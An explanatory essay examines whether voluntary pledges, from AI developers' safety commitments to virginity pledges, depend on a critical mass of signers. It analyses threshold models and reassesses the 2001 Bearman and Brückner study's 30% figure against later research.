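# Critical mass in voluntary commitments and AI developers' safety pledges

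## What critical mass means, and how a pledge could depend on it

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise about one's own conduct that no law requires. Drinkers have pledged to give up alcohol, teenagers to put off sex until marriage, and chemical manufacturers to run safer plants. Since 2023, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have also made pledges, for instance to test their most capable systems for dangers before releasing them. How much effort organisers should put into collecting signatures depends on what each additional signature achieves. People often assume that a pledge has a critical mass, a share of signers below which it achieves little and above which it achieves much more.

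People who hold this view often put the share at about 30% of a person's peers. The figure comes from Bearman and Brückner's *Promising the Future* (2001), a study of virginity pledges in American schools. The two sociologists reported it as a ceiling, and only in schools where students found most of their opposite-sex friends and partners among their schoolmates. In those schools, the pledge stopped delaying sex once more than about 30% of students had taken it.

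Press accounts probably helped people mistake the upper limit for a minimum. According to Beliefnet's *virginity pledgers delay sex* (2001), Bearman said that the effect was greatest when about 30% had pledged and wore away at 40 or 50%. Time reported that pledges were less likely to stick in a group that had grown too big to feel exclusive, or had shrunk until it lost its "critical mass of peer pressure". Anyone who remembered only "30%" and "critical mass" would arrive at the common claim that 30% is the minimum.

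### Uptake, compliance and the pledge effect

Asking whether a pledge works means asking whether signing spreads, whether the signers do what they promised, and whether they do it because they signed.

Suppose someone in an office of 40 people passes round a promise to cycle to work at least three days a week through June. Twelve people sign, so the uptake is twelve and the participation share is 30%. Nine of the twelve keep the promise, so compliance is 75%. Seven of those nine were already cycling three days a week in May and would have carried on, so signing changed what two people did. The pledge effect is the difference between what signers do and what the same people would have done unsigned. Here it is two in twelve, or about 17 percentage points. Of the 28 people who did not sign, four (14%) cycle that often anyway. The gap between signers and non-signers is therefore 61 points, but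 the other 44 points are due to selection, because people who would have cycled anyway were more likely to sign.

These quantities can move in different directions as a pledge grows. Suppose the office manager presses everyone to sign, and all 40 do. Eleven of them would have cycled anyway. If signing still shifts one person in six, about 18 people will cycle, and compliance will fall from 75% to about 45% even though the pledge has the same effect per signer as before. A fall in compliance after a recruitment drive is therefore weak evidence that the pledge has become too popular, and high compliance among a few early signers is also weak evidence that it had any effect.

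Nobody can observe what a signer would have done without signing, so researchers compare signers with similar non-signers. In a later analysis of teenage pledgers, summarised by the Guttmacher Institute, researchers matched 289 teenagers who had pledged with 645 who had not, using 112 factors from before the pledge. This method requires a large population with many non-signers. When the signers are half a dozen companies and nearly all their rivals have also signed, there are hardly any non-signers to match them with.

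### How signing spreads

"Critical mass" began as a physics term for the amount of radioactive material that a nuclear explosion needs. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter turned the idea into a general model of social behaviour. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes a model in which people face a yes-or-no choice, differ in what they want, and find yes more attractive as more of some reference group chooses it. Schelling applied it to attendance at faculty seminars and to pick-up volleyball games, which survive only while enough people expect enough others to turn up.

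*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses riots as its running example. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. Joining becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, and people differ in how much safety they want. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody joins the first rioter.

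The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a lunatic. If a friend persuaded either of the two people with threshold 2 in the second crowd to join early, the remaining 98 would follow.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. When the thresholds are close together, at most about six people riot. Once their standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

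No single percentage could therefore serve as the critical mass for pledges in general, because the tipping point depends on how thresholds are distributed in a particular group. Nor can the number of signers alone show how close a pledge is to that point. When a pledge stalls at three signers, one more signature may lead everyone else to sign, or those three may be the only parties who will ever sign.

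However, the model explains uptake, and unlike someone who joins a riot, someone who joins a pledge has so far only signed up to act. One can also apply the model to keeping the promise, with each signer watching how many others keep theirs. The cascade can then also run backwards, as in the "reverse bandwagon" Granovetter described, in which a few people leave a riot and prompt others to go home.

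Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described a situation closer to that of a company considering a costly promise. He treated joining a "self-restraining coalition" as a yes-or-no choice and looked for k, the smallest number of people who gain by restraining themselves together even if no one else does. Members end up worse off if fewer than k people join and better off if k or more do, although those who stay out then gain more than the members.

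A coalition that reaches k may or may not hold together. In some situations, restraint becomes each person's own best choice once enough others have adopted it, so the arrangement sustains itself and the organiser's job is to get participation to that point. In others, which Schelling analysed as a many-person prisoner's dilemma, every member would still do better by quitting, however many have joined. Such a coalition can be well worth having, but to hold together it needs an enforceable contract, coercion, or a way of making each party's choice conditional on everybody else's. An organiser who has found a critical mass of signers should want to know which situation they are in.

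### What each further contribution adds

Even if everyone who signs a pledge keeps it, the tenth to do so may matter more or less than the first. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) describes this with a production function, a curve that relates how much people have contributed to how much of the shared benefit they get.

Their plainest example is a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first resident to call city hall gives the hole a 40% chance of repair, the second raises that to 70%, and the third to 80%. By the sixth call the chance is 90% and further calls can add little, so returns are decelerating. In a poor district with no political influence, the first 20 calls bring the chance to only 1% and the next 20 to 10%, but another 20 worry city hall and raise it to 90%, so returns are accelerating.

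The two curves produce different failures. With decelerating returns, somebody usually starts, because the first contribution adds the most, but contributions stop short of the full benefit as latecomers see that theirs would add little. With accelerating returns, the early contributions achieve almost nothing, so a group of similar people with modest resources tends not to start, even when every one of them would gain if all took part. If somebody does make those early contributions, each one makes the next more worthwhile and participation snowballs.

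Who is in the group matters as much as the shape of the curve. Oliver and colleagues imagined 1,000 homeowners who would each lose $20,000 if the local school closed, and a $100,000 legal campaign that would certainly save it. If each dollar raised the chance of success by one in 100,000, it would be worth 20 cents to a single owner, so no owner acting alone would pay. A property developer about to sell 50 of the houses would have $1 million at stake. Each dollar would be worth $10 to the developer, who would come out $900,000 ahead by paying the whole bill. These sociologists used "critical mass" to mean the few people like this developer who contribute heavily while the majority do little or nothing. Because the term in this sense refers to particular contributors and not to a percentage of signers, it may be worth asking who has signed a pledge as well as how many have.

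In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell reviewed the journal citations of their work and concluded that most were gratuitous or picked out a single point. One of the neglected points bears directly on pledges. They thought contracts and conventions were the most suitable remedy when each contribution adds more than the one before, because it is irrational to go first without some assurance that others will contribute too.

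### Four possible curves

A graph of the pledge effect against the participation share could be a flat line. A signer who promised out of conviction, or whose lawyers worry about broken public statements, may behave the same whether two or two hundred others have signed. More signatures would still do good, because each adds a party whose conduct changes somewhat, but they wouldn't increase the pledge's effect on the other signers.

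Or the line could stay near zero until there is a critical mass, then rise. The common claim about 30% assumes this shape. It is plausible where a lone signer would lose business by keeping the promise, but would lose less once most competitors had bound themselves to the same promise.

A line that rises early and levels off would fit a pledge that works by making signers feel accompanied and encouraged. The first few fellow signers provide most of that support, and the fortieth makes no difference to it.

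The last possibility is a line that rises and then falls, a form of what economists would call non-monotonic returns. A promise that sets people apart can have less effect on them when nearly everybody has made it. If the effect falls to zero, the share at which it does so is a ceiling. Oliver and colleagues' theory can't produce this shape, because they assumed that a further contribution never does harm, so the shape needs a separate explanation based on what signing means to the signer.

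The pledge effect and the production function measure different things, so they can have different shapes for the same pledge. Suppose ten laboratories each handle a dangerous microbe, a leak from any one of them would start an epidemic, and signing makes each equally more careful. The pledge effect is then flat. But the production function accelerates, meaning that each additional careful laboratory adds more to public safety than the last, because nine careful laboratories offer limited protection against a leak from the tenth.

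Evidence from a narrow range of shares is not enough to tell these curves apart. Below 30%, a curve that will keep rising looks much like one that will soon level off or fall. A pledge that everyone in an industry must sign provides only one data point, at a share of 100%.

### A share of whom?

Suppose six AI companies sign a safety pledge. If their peers are the twenty companies that train large models, the participation share is 30%. The share rises to 100% if only frontier developers count, meaning companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, and the six signatories are the only ones. Changing the peer group therefore moves the pledge from the supposed critical mass to complete coverage, even though the signatures and every company's conduct stay the same.

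Schelling saw that the choice depends on the problem and can't be settled by definition. If shipowners want a lighthouse, the number who contribute matters, because enough of them can cover the cost however many others use the light for free. If whalers want to save the whales, the number who stay outside the agreement matters, because once enough vessels hunt freely, no amount of restraint by the rest will be worthwhile. Both numbers matter in his example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. With 100 owners, the harbour stays clear if 90 agree to sail only a third of the time, since 30 of their vessels are then on the water alongside the 10 that never joined. With 120 owners, all of them must agree, so adding 20 owners raises the necessary share from 90% to 100% and the necessary number from 90 to 120.

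People may not weigh their peers equally, either. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot when half the crowd has joined. If 48 of the 100 people around him are rioting, he would hold back if he counted everyone equally. But 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend double. He therefore perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

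So the right denominator is whichever group affects what the signer stands to lose or its reasons for acting, and one signer can have several such groups. If an AI company fears losing a sale because it stopped to run a safety test, its peers are the firms that would make the sale instead. If it cares about its standing with researchers it hopes to hire, its peers are the other employers those researchers would consider, which might include universities and start-ups that nobody has asked to sign.

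## The 2001 study of virginity pledges in American schools

In 1993 the Southern Baptist Church, a large Protestant denomination, started a programme that asked teenagers to promise not to have sex until marriage. Other churches and youth groups took up the idea, and within a few years about 2.5 million young Americans had made the promise in public or in writing. Bearman and Brückner write that pledgers could buy pledge rings and music, attend stadium rallies, and go to summer camps for pledgers only. Schools were mostly uninvolved. Some let pledge groups use their grounds before or after lessons, but they didn't sponsor the pledge or reward students for taking it, and students who had signed a pledge card didn't have to show it to anyone.

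The two sociologists used data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, known as Add Health, a nationally representative survey of students in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18). Between September 1994 and April 1995, more than 90,000 students at 141 schools filled in a questionnaire in class. They named their five best male and five best female friends, which allowed researchers to map the friendships in a whole school. Interviewers then questioned 20,745 students at home in 1995, and 14,787 of them again in 1996. For the questions about sex, students listened through earphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so that neither their parents nor the interviewer would know their answers.

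At the first home interview, students said whether they had ever taken a virginity pledge. Bearman and Brückner kept only those who had not yet had sex, leaving out 44% of the students interviewed, and looked at who first had sex before the second interview. Any pledge therefore came before the behaviour it was supposed to affect. Their main analysis covers 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic students, of whom 1,060 had pledged. In the whole group, 690 first had sex during the study.

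Bearman and Brückner analysed 997 Black students separately and found no average effect of pledging, but they warned against treating this as a racial difference. Black students in the survey had sex earlier on average, so more of them were excluded for having already had sex. Pledgers were more likely than non-pledgers to remain in the sample, which could hide an effect the pledge had already had.

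### The average effect

Bearman and Brückner used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly people who have not yet done something start to do it. They reported the results as relative risks, each of which is the rate at which pledgers first had sex divided by the rate for otherwise similar non-pledgers. A value of 1 means the pledge made no difference, and a value below 1 means pledgers were slower to start.

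The average relative risk for pledgers was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.83), so their rate of first sex was 34% lower than that of non-pledgers. If 10 in every 1,000 non-pledgers who were still virgins had sex for the first time each month, which is close to the pace in the survey, the figure for pledgers would be 6.6 in 1,000. After a year, about 114 of 1,000 non-pledgers would have had sex, compared with 76 of 1,000 pledgers. A 34% lower rate can therefore produce a gap of only about four percentage points over a year, and it doesn't mean that 34% of pledgers kept their promise.

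Pledgers were more religious than non-pledgers and more likely to think their parents would disapprove of them having sex. The model adjusted for both, and for many other influences, including family structure, school grades, physical maturity and whether the student was in a romantic relationship. Bearman and Brückner concluded that the remaining 34% was an effect of the pledge rather than selection.

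Newspapers reported that pledgers delayed first sex by 18 months. In an Associated Press (2001) report, Bearman called this "a pure pledge effect", meaning the delay that remained after he and Brückner had allowed for other differences between pledgers and non-pledgers. However, their paper gives no adjusted delay in months. Its appendix compares the unadjusted median ages at which the two groups first had sex, and in the sample they analysed the gap is 15 months for girls and 20 months for boys. These gaps average about 18 months, so the reported figure may owe a good deal to differences between the groups that pledging did not cause.

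The effect also depended on age. Bearman and Brückner estimated it separately for three age groups and found that pledgers between 15½ and 17½ began having sex at about half the rate of similar non-pledgers. The estimates for younger and older students also suggested a delay, but either result could have been due to chance. When pledgers did first have sex, their odds of using contraception were about a third lower than those of other students.

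### Open and closed schools

To find out whether the number of fellow pledgers mattered, Bearman and Brückner had to decide who a teenager's peers were. Some teenagers find most of their friends and partners outside their school, so for each school the researchers calculated what fraction of the opposite-sex friends and romantic partners named by students also went there. They called a school socially closed if the fraction was 83% or more, and socially open if it was lower.

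By this definition, 44 schools (about 30%) were closed, and they had about 30% of the students. Closed schools were slightly larger on average than open ones, and some schools outside the cities were open.

The researchers then measured the percentage of students of the same sex in each school who had pledged. In open schools, a lone pledger had a relative risk of 1.00, the same as a similar non-pledger's, and each additional percentage point of pledgers multiplied the relative risk by 0.98. In closed schools, a lone pledger had a relative risk of 0.39, a rate 61% lower than that of a similar non-pledger. Each additional percentage point multiplied this by 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.029, so the pledge became less effective as it spread.

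If p is the percentage of same-sex students who have pledged, the relative risk is 0.98^p in an open school and 0.39 × 1.029^p in a closed one. The table gives the values for several shares, and an average weighted 70% to open schools and 30% to closed ones, as in the sample. Bearman and Brückner did not calculate this average, but it may help explain how people came to misread their result.

| Share of pledgers | Open school | Closed school | Weighted average |
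|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 1.63 | 0.74 |

When 30% of students had pledged, pledgers in open schools started having sex at a rate 45% lower than similar non-pledgers, compared with 8% lower in closed schools. The pledge's effect in closed schools falls to zero when about 33% of students have pledged.

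All these values come from coefficients rounded to two decimal places in the paper, and small rounding errors compound over 30 or 40 percentage points. Because of rounding alone, the closed-school curve could reach 1 anywhere between about 24% and 51%. Bearman and Brückner, who presumably used the unrounded coefficients, put the crossing at about 30%.

### What happens at 30%

In closed schools, the pledge weakened well before the share of students who had signed reached the 30% ceiling. It reduced the rate of first sex by 61% for a lone pledger, but by only 31% once a fifth of students had signed. An organiser who aimed for 30% in such a school would keep recruiting until the pledge had almost no effect.

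In open schools, which most students attended, the estimated effect was larger at 30% pledgers than at 20% and still growing. These schools also had no critical mass, because in the model each extra percentage point of pledgers reduces the rate by the same 2%, beginning with the first.

Bearman and Brückner's abstract says that pledging delays sex only where there are "some, but not too many, pledgers". The phrase combines results from two types of school. "Some" comes from the open schools, where a lone pledger got no benefit, and "not too many" comes from the closed schools, where a lone pledger got the most benefit. The researchers found no sign that the pledge effect rose and then fell within either type as the share of pledgers grew. They checked by sorting schools into bands, such as 0 to 15%, 15 to 30%, 30 to 40% and above 40%, and trying different boundaries.

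Bearman himself later combined the two in *Do Virginity Pledges Work?*, an interview for the American documentary series POV. He said that a pledge had no effect if no one else in a student's community had pledged, and no benefit if more than 30% had. No school in the study fits both parts of that description.

The weighted average may explain why Bearman reportedly told the press that the pledge worked best at about 30%. As more students pledge, the pledge works better in open schools and worse in closed ones, and the average relative risk falls at first, reaches its lowest point at almost exactly 30%, and then rises. Neither the paper nor the press report mentions this average. A 30% target would be bad advice for any particular school, because an open school would do better to keep recruiting past that point and a closed one would do better to stop much earlier.

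Other summaries repeated the finding that pledges stop working when too many students take them, but left out that this depends on the type of school. In open schools, the fitted trend points the other way. The Guttmacher Institute wrote that pledges worked only where pledgers were a minority. RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), a commentary from an American research organisation, reported that pledges are ineffective if all the young people in a school or community take them.

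Bearman and Brückner had a reason to think the ceiling was general. They believed that the pledge worked by giving students a distinctive identity, which it could do only while pledgers were in a minority. In an open school, pledgers may be a majority of the students but still a minority among the people they spend time with. The missing ceiling might therefore mean only that the school was the wrong group in which to count pledgers. This conjecture is reasonable, but testing it would require a count of the pledgers among each student's friends outside school, which the researchers didn't have.

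The closest thing to a critical mass in the study is an estimate for the youngest students in open schools, aged 12½ to 15½. Their relative risk started at 3.73 with no other pledgers and fell by 8% with each percentage point increase in the share of pledgers, dropping below 1 at about 16%. Taken literally, a young teenager's pledge backfired when few others had pledged and began to work once about one student in six had. However, the 3.73 estimate was too imprecise to distinguish statistically from 1, and Bearman and Brückner did not claim to have found a minimum.

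### How well the evidence supports a ceiling

Only 14 schools had 30% or more pledgers, and eight of those were closed schools. Those eight contributed 141 students to the analysis, including 85 pledgers. If these 85 began having sex at the same pace as the whole sample, only about ten did so before the second interview.

Ten or so events can't show much about what happens above 30%. The ceiling depends mainly on a trend across all the closed schools, including the many with few pledgers. The model assumes that each additional percentage point of pledgers changes the relative risk by the same proportion, and 30% is where the resulting curve meets the line for no effect. The evidence that the pledge was weaker in closed schools with more pledgers is therefore better than the evidence about where, or even whether, its effect reached zero.

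When the researchers analyzed all the schools together, they found no reliable relationship between the share of students who had pledged and the pledge's effect. They found one only when they let that relationship differ between open and closed schools. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction because it involves three variables: whether the student had pledged, how many others had, and what type of school it was.

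Two real and opposite trends would cancel out when combined, but researchers who divide their data in enough ways will also sometimes find opposite trends by chance. Bearman and Brückner examined many other features of schools, including their size, their type and how central pledgers were in the friendship network, and dropped them from the model because they made no significant difference. It supports their result that they had a theoretical reason to look at social closure and reported that the pattern did not depend on the exact 83% cutoff.

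The statistical support was modest. Adding the three terms that let the effect on pledgers vary by context improved the model's fit with a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The open-school trend was significant only in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it checks for an effect in one direction. The factor of 1.05, which separates the closed-school trend from the open-school one, had a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.10. If the true value were 1.01 and the other estimates stayed the same, the pledge would become slightly stronger with more pledgers even in closed schools, and there would be no ceiling.

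The interaction was strong only among students younger than 15½. In the middle age group, where the average effect of the pledge was clearest, Bearman and Brückner described the effect as "individualized", meaning that it depended little on how many others had pledged. Among students of 17½ and over, neither the pledge nor the share of pledgers made a significant difference.

### Relative risks above 1

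Above about 33%, the closed-school formula gives relative risks greater than 1, as if taking the pledge made students have sex sooner. Bearman and Brückner's theory had predicted that the effect would disappear, and they did not think it had reversed. They attributed the result to pledgers in these schools catching up.

The 2001 study compared pledgers and non-pledgers to two bathtubs that will both eventually be full. The pledgers' tub fills more slowly at first, so if both are to be full at about the same time, its tap must at some point run faster than the other's. A hazard rate is like the flow from the tap at a particular moment. If the pledge has held students back for a while, more of them are still virgins later on, and for a time they may start having sex at a faster rate than non-pledgers, even though a smaller share of them have had sex overall.

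If this is right, a relative risk above 1 results from an earlier delay, so the pledge must have worked in those schools at some point. The 30% figure would also be less meaningful as a ceiling, because the relative risk in a school would depend partly on when the researchers visited. They measured the share of pledgers in each school only once and did not know when each student had pledged, so they couldn't follow a school as its pledge movement grew.

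The results by age fit this explanation poorly. If pledgers catch up as they get older, relative risks above 1 should appear mainly among older students. But in closed schools the pledge weakened most clearly among the youngest students, who had had the least time to fall behind. The estimates imply that their relative risk reached 1 when about 27% of students had pledged, a lower share than for either older group. The explanation could still hold if catching up depends on how long a school has had a pledge movement, but nobody measured that.

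### Different pledgers in different schools

The kind of student who pledges may change as the pledge spreads. The first 3% of students to sign are probably the most determined, but by the time 40% have signed, many may have done so because their friends did. The gap between pledgers and non-pledgers would then shrink as more students signed, even if the effect of signing on each kind of student did not change.

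The model adjusted for religiosity and much else, but not for determination that the survey did not measure. The journal's reviewers raised this problem, and Bearman and Brückner replied that such a change in determination would have to happen in closed schools and not in open ones. They looked for a characteristic of students, parents or schools that would explain this and found none. For example, the pattern did not appear when they replaced social closure with school size. The reviewers had also suggested a statistical correction, but the researchers could not apply it because they did not know when each student had pledged.

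Their reply deals with the simplest version of the objection, since a general dilution of pledgers would have weakened the effect in open schools too. But dilution might be worse in closed schools, because a student whose friends nearly all attend the same school is more exposed to pressure from schoolmates to sign, and a promise made under pressure may mean less to the student. In that case, organisers would still have a reason not to push for more signatures, since reluctant signers get little out of signing, but committed signers would lose nothing when others joined them.

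The researchers ruled out one other explanation. If most students in a closed school had pledged, those who wanted a sexual partner might have had to try to change a pledger's mind. Non-pledgers would then have had more trouble finding partners as the pledge spread, and their own rate should have changed. But the share of pledgers made almost no difference to non-pledgers in either type of school.

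### Whether the pledge delayed sex at all

All of this assumes that the 34% average effect was real. Bearman and Brückner used regression to adjust for differences between pledgers and non-pledgers, but later researchers doubted that this was enough to remove selection effects. Regression keeps every non-pledger in the comparison and estimates how much each characteristic matters, often by assuming that each step on a scale has the same effect. When few non-pledgers resemble the typical pledger, the result can depend heavily on such assumptions.

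Matching deals with this by choosing a comparison group that resembles the pledgers from the start. In *Patient Teenagers?* (2009), Rosenbaum used the same Add Health survey to compare 289 pledgers with 645 non-pledgers. She began with 3,440 students aged 15 or over who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge, and counted as pledgers those who reported a pledge at the 1996 interview. In 1995, 41% of these future pledgers attended a religious youth group every week, compared with 18% of the others.

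For each pledger, Rosenbaum looked for non-pledgers who had given similar answers in 1995, before the pledge. She required an exact match on whether the student expected to feel guilty about having sex, and on weekly attendance at church or a youth group. She also calculated a propensity score, the estimated probability that a student with given characteristics will later pledge, and picked the three closest non-pledgers for each pledger. One non-pledger could match several pledgers, so she ended up with fewer than three non-pledgers per pledger. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on any characteristic she measured, and 39% of the matched non-pledgers had attended a youth group every week.

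Five years after the pledge, pledgers and matched non-pledgers had similar sexual behaviour. About 73% of pledgers and 76% of non-pledgers had had sex. Pledgers had started about half a year later on average, but the confidence interval ran from three months earlier to 15 months later, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. Of the pledgers, 82% now said they had never pledged.

Pledgers and matched non-pledgers did differ in their use of contraception. Among unmarried people who had had sex, 24% of pledgers had always used a condom in the past year, compared with 34% of matched non-pledgers. Pledgers were also less likely to have always used some form of birth control (46% against 52%). If the pledge had any lasting effect on these teenagers, it may have been that they took fewer precautions. Bearman and Brückner's own follow-up, *After the promise* (2005), tested urine samples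 from Add Health participants for sexually transmitted infections. Bearman told POV that pledgers had statistically the same infection rates as everyone else, partly because they were less likely to use condoms the first time they had sex.

However, another careful study did find a delay. In *Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (2008), Martino, Elliott and colleagues surveyed a different national sample of 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone in 2001 and interviewed them again one and three years later. They also used propensity scores, but as weights, so that the non-pledgers who most resembled pledgers counted most. A non-pledger with a probability p of pledging got a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 3 for someone with a 75% chance of pledging and 0.25 for someone with a 20% chance.

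On this basis, 33.6% of pledgers had sex within three years, and an estimated 42.4% of similar teenagers would have done so without the pledge, so the estimated effect of the pledge was almost nine percentage points. When Martino and colleagues adjusted for the same characteristics by regression alone, the gap was almost three times as large. Bearman and Brückner also used regression alone, so their 34% may be much too high, although the error may not be the same size in both surveys.

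### Why the later studies disagree

The two later studies sampled different groups. Rosenbaum excluded students under 15 and anyone who had already pledged by 1995, so her pledgers had joined the movement fairly late. She set the age limit because Add Health had not asked younger students about their attitudes to sex and birth control. Martino and colleagues included children as young as 12 and counted anyone who had pledged before the first interview. Both results could be right if pledges work better on younger teenagers or on the enthusiasts who sign first.

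The two studies also controlled for selection to different degrees. Rosenbaum matched students on 112 characteristics, including how guilty they expected to feel about having sex. Martino and colleagues used 22, and guilt wasn't among them. A teenager who would feel guilty about having sex is more likely both to pledge and to wait, so some of the nine-point difference that Martino and colleagues found may come from guilt that students would have felt without pledging.

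Unreliable answers complicate both comparisons. In *Many Teenagers Who Say They Have Taken a Virginity Pledge Retract That Statement*, Hollander summarised an analysis of Add Health in which half of the students who reported a pledge at the first interview reported none about a year later. Those who had started having sex between the interviews were especially likely to change their answer. Some students Rosenbaum counted as non-pledgers may therefore have pledged and then forgotten or disowned it, which would make the groups look more alike than they were. But pledgers may also under-report sex, which would make a pledge look effective when it wasn't.

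The disagreement is also smaller than the headlines suggest. Rosenbaum estimated that pledging reduced the proportion who had had sex after five years by 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 9.6 points to an increase of 2.4. An effect as large as the one Martino and colleagues found over three years is just within that range. Her study gives good reason to doubt a large, lasting effect on older teenagers, but it can't exclude a modest one.

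None of these researchers assigned the pledge at random. Rosenbaum pointed to a randomised experiment ordered by Congress in which abstinence-only programmes did not change teenagers' sexual behaviour, but it tested courses, not the pledge itself. Given all the evidence, the pledge's average effect was probably smaller than 34%, and it may have been close to zero for teenagers who pledged at 15 or later.

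This makes the finding about open and closed schools harder to trust. If much of the original 34% was due to selection, selection may also explain some of the variation with the share of pledgers. The finding could still be right, since the average effect could be near zero if the pledge worked in some schools and failed in others.

No published study appears to have re-estimated how the effect of a virginity pledge changes with the share of students who have pledged. Martino and colleagues could not, because they interviewed one teenager per household and had no count of pledgers in each school. Rosenbaum used the survey that produced the original result, but she reported only an average across all pledgers. The 30% ceiling therefore still depends on a single analysis of pledges that students reported in 1995.

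## Why the share of signers might matter: minority identity and tipping points

The theory behind the 30% ceiling suggests why a promise might become less effective as more people make it. Bearman and Brückner described the virginity pledge as an identity movement, meaning that it gives people a way of understanding themselves, but only while they mix with fellow members and see themselves as a distinct group.

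Researchers who study conventions, such as which greeting or name a group uses, instead expect a committed minority to have little effect until it reaches a certain share of the group, and then to win over nearly everyone else. In one well-known experiment, that share was about 25%, which is close enough to 30% that the two figures look like estimates of the same thing.

### How a pledge becomes an identity

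Suppose a teenager pledges in public and wears a ring. Her classmates know that she differs from those who have not pledged. She spends time with other pledgers, who treat the promise as part of who she is, so breaking it would mean acting out of character as well as going back on her word. According to Bearman and Brückner, identity and fellowship were what the movement had to offer its members. Most of this happened in local groups, because more than 80 independent organisations sponsored pledges, national leadership was weak, and there were no formal membership records.

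Growth then weakens commitment. Once a large part of the school has pledged, being a pledger no longer sets anyone apart, so students have less reason to join. Pledgers also have more routine contact with students who have not pledged, whose influence competes with the group's. Bearman and Brückner concluded that identity movements are minority movements by nature, and that a policy of getting every teenager to pledge would defeat itself.

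The argument about contact is weaker than the argument about distinctiveness. If students mix at random, 90% of the schoolmates a pledger meets are non-pledgers when 10% of the school has pledged, but only 60% are non-pledgers when 40% has pledged. Growth increases contact with non-pledgers only if early pledgers keep mostly to themselves and later ones don't. That is plausible for a movement with its own rallies and summer camps, but Bearman and Brückner did not test it.

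### Recruitment slows too

If joining becomes less attractive as the pledge spreads, recruitment should slow down. Bearman and Brückner tested this on 6,849 students who had neither pledged nor had sex by the first interview, 699 of whom reported a pledge at the second. Other things being equal, a student's chance of pledging rose by about one percentage point for every extra percentage point of schoolmates of the same sex who had pledged. This continued until about 40% had pledged, after which the chance levelled off and then fell.

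Bearman and Brückner took this as confirmation, but other theories predict much the same result. In a school where 40% of students had already pledged, the remaining students would include most of those who were never going to pledge. Recruitment would slow because fewer willing students were left, even if the pledge identity was just as attractive as before. Granovetter's threshold model can also produce a similar slowdown without reference to identity.

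There is also little evidence for the downturn itself. Few schools had even 30% pledgers. The researchers also fitted a curve with a squared term, and such a curve has to turn down eventually if its growth is slowing.

Bearman and Brückner expected recruitment and commitment to weaken at the same threshold, but in closed schools recruitment kept rising until the share of signers was about ten percentage points above the level at which the pledge stopped delaying sex. Both estimates are imprecise, so the gap may not be real. If it is, students in a closed school could become more willing to sign the pledge after it had stopped working, and brisk recruitment would not be evidence that it still worked.

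### The lone pledger

Bearman and Brückner wrote that pledging "outside a community of pledgers provides no protection". This matches their results for open schools, where a lone pledger got no benefit, but not for closed schools, where a lone pledger benefited the most. In open schools, the effect was as large as for a lone pledger in a closed school only when almost half the students had pledged.

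According to the theory, pledgers need both fellow members and outsiders to differ from. The results from open schools fit the need for fellow members, and those from closed schools fit the need for outsiders. But if pledgers need both, the pledge's effect within a single school should rise as the first few students join and fall as more do. The researchers found no such pattern in either type of school.

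The stronger defence is that the figure for lone pledgers comes from extending a fitted line down to 0%, and may describe few actual students. Another possible defence is that a student who was the only pledger at her school had fellow pledgers at church. The measure of social closure could have missed them because it counted only friends and partners of the opposite sex. This defence is weaker because students in open schools had more friends elsewhere, yet lone pledgers there got no benefit.

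The closed-school result may have more to do with reputation than with community. In a closed school, most of a student's potential partners know about her pledge, and she can't easily avoid them. She would have this reputation even if no one else pledged, and it would fade as pledging became common, because one more pledger would attract little notice.

Bearman and Brückner's separate analysis of Black students provides some further evidence that the pattern is real. In closed schools, the estimated relative risk for a lone Black pledger was about 0.32, and it rose by about 8% with each percentage point of pledgers. At that rate, it would reach 1 when only about 15% of students had pledged. The estimates depend on 152 students who first had sex during the study, so they offer modest support for the idea that a pledge weakens as it spreads, but none for the 30% figure in particular.

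A rival explanation is that non-pledgers who were short of partners persuaded pledgers to have sex. Bearman and Brückner argue against this because non-pledgers' own rate of first sex hardly varied with the share of pledgers. Their argument is not conclusive, because that rate could also have stayed the same if non-pledgers usually succeeded in persuading pledgers.

### How a minority changes a convention

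In the coordination account, people follow a convention because they benefit from matching others, which requires no sense of belonging. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to replace one convention with another in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members worked in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how large the group was.

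Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who used the same new name in every round, whatever their partners did. In five groups, confederates made up 21% of the total or less, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took hold only in the group with the extra one.

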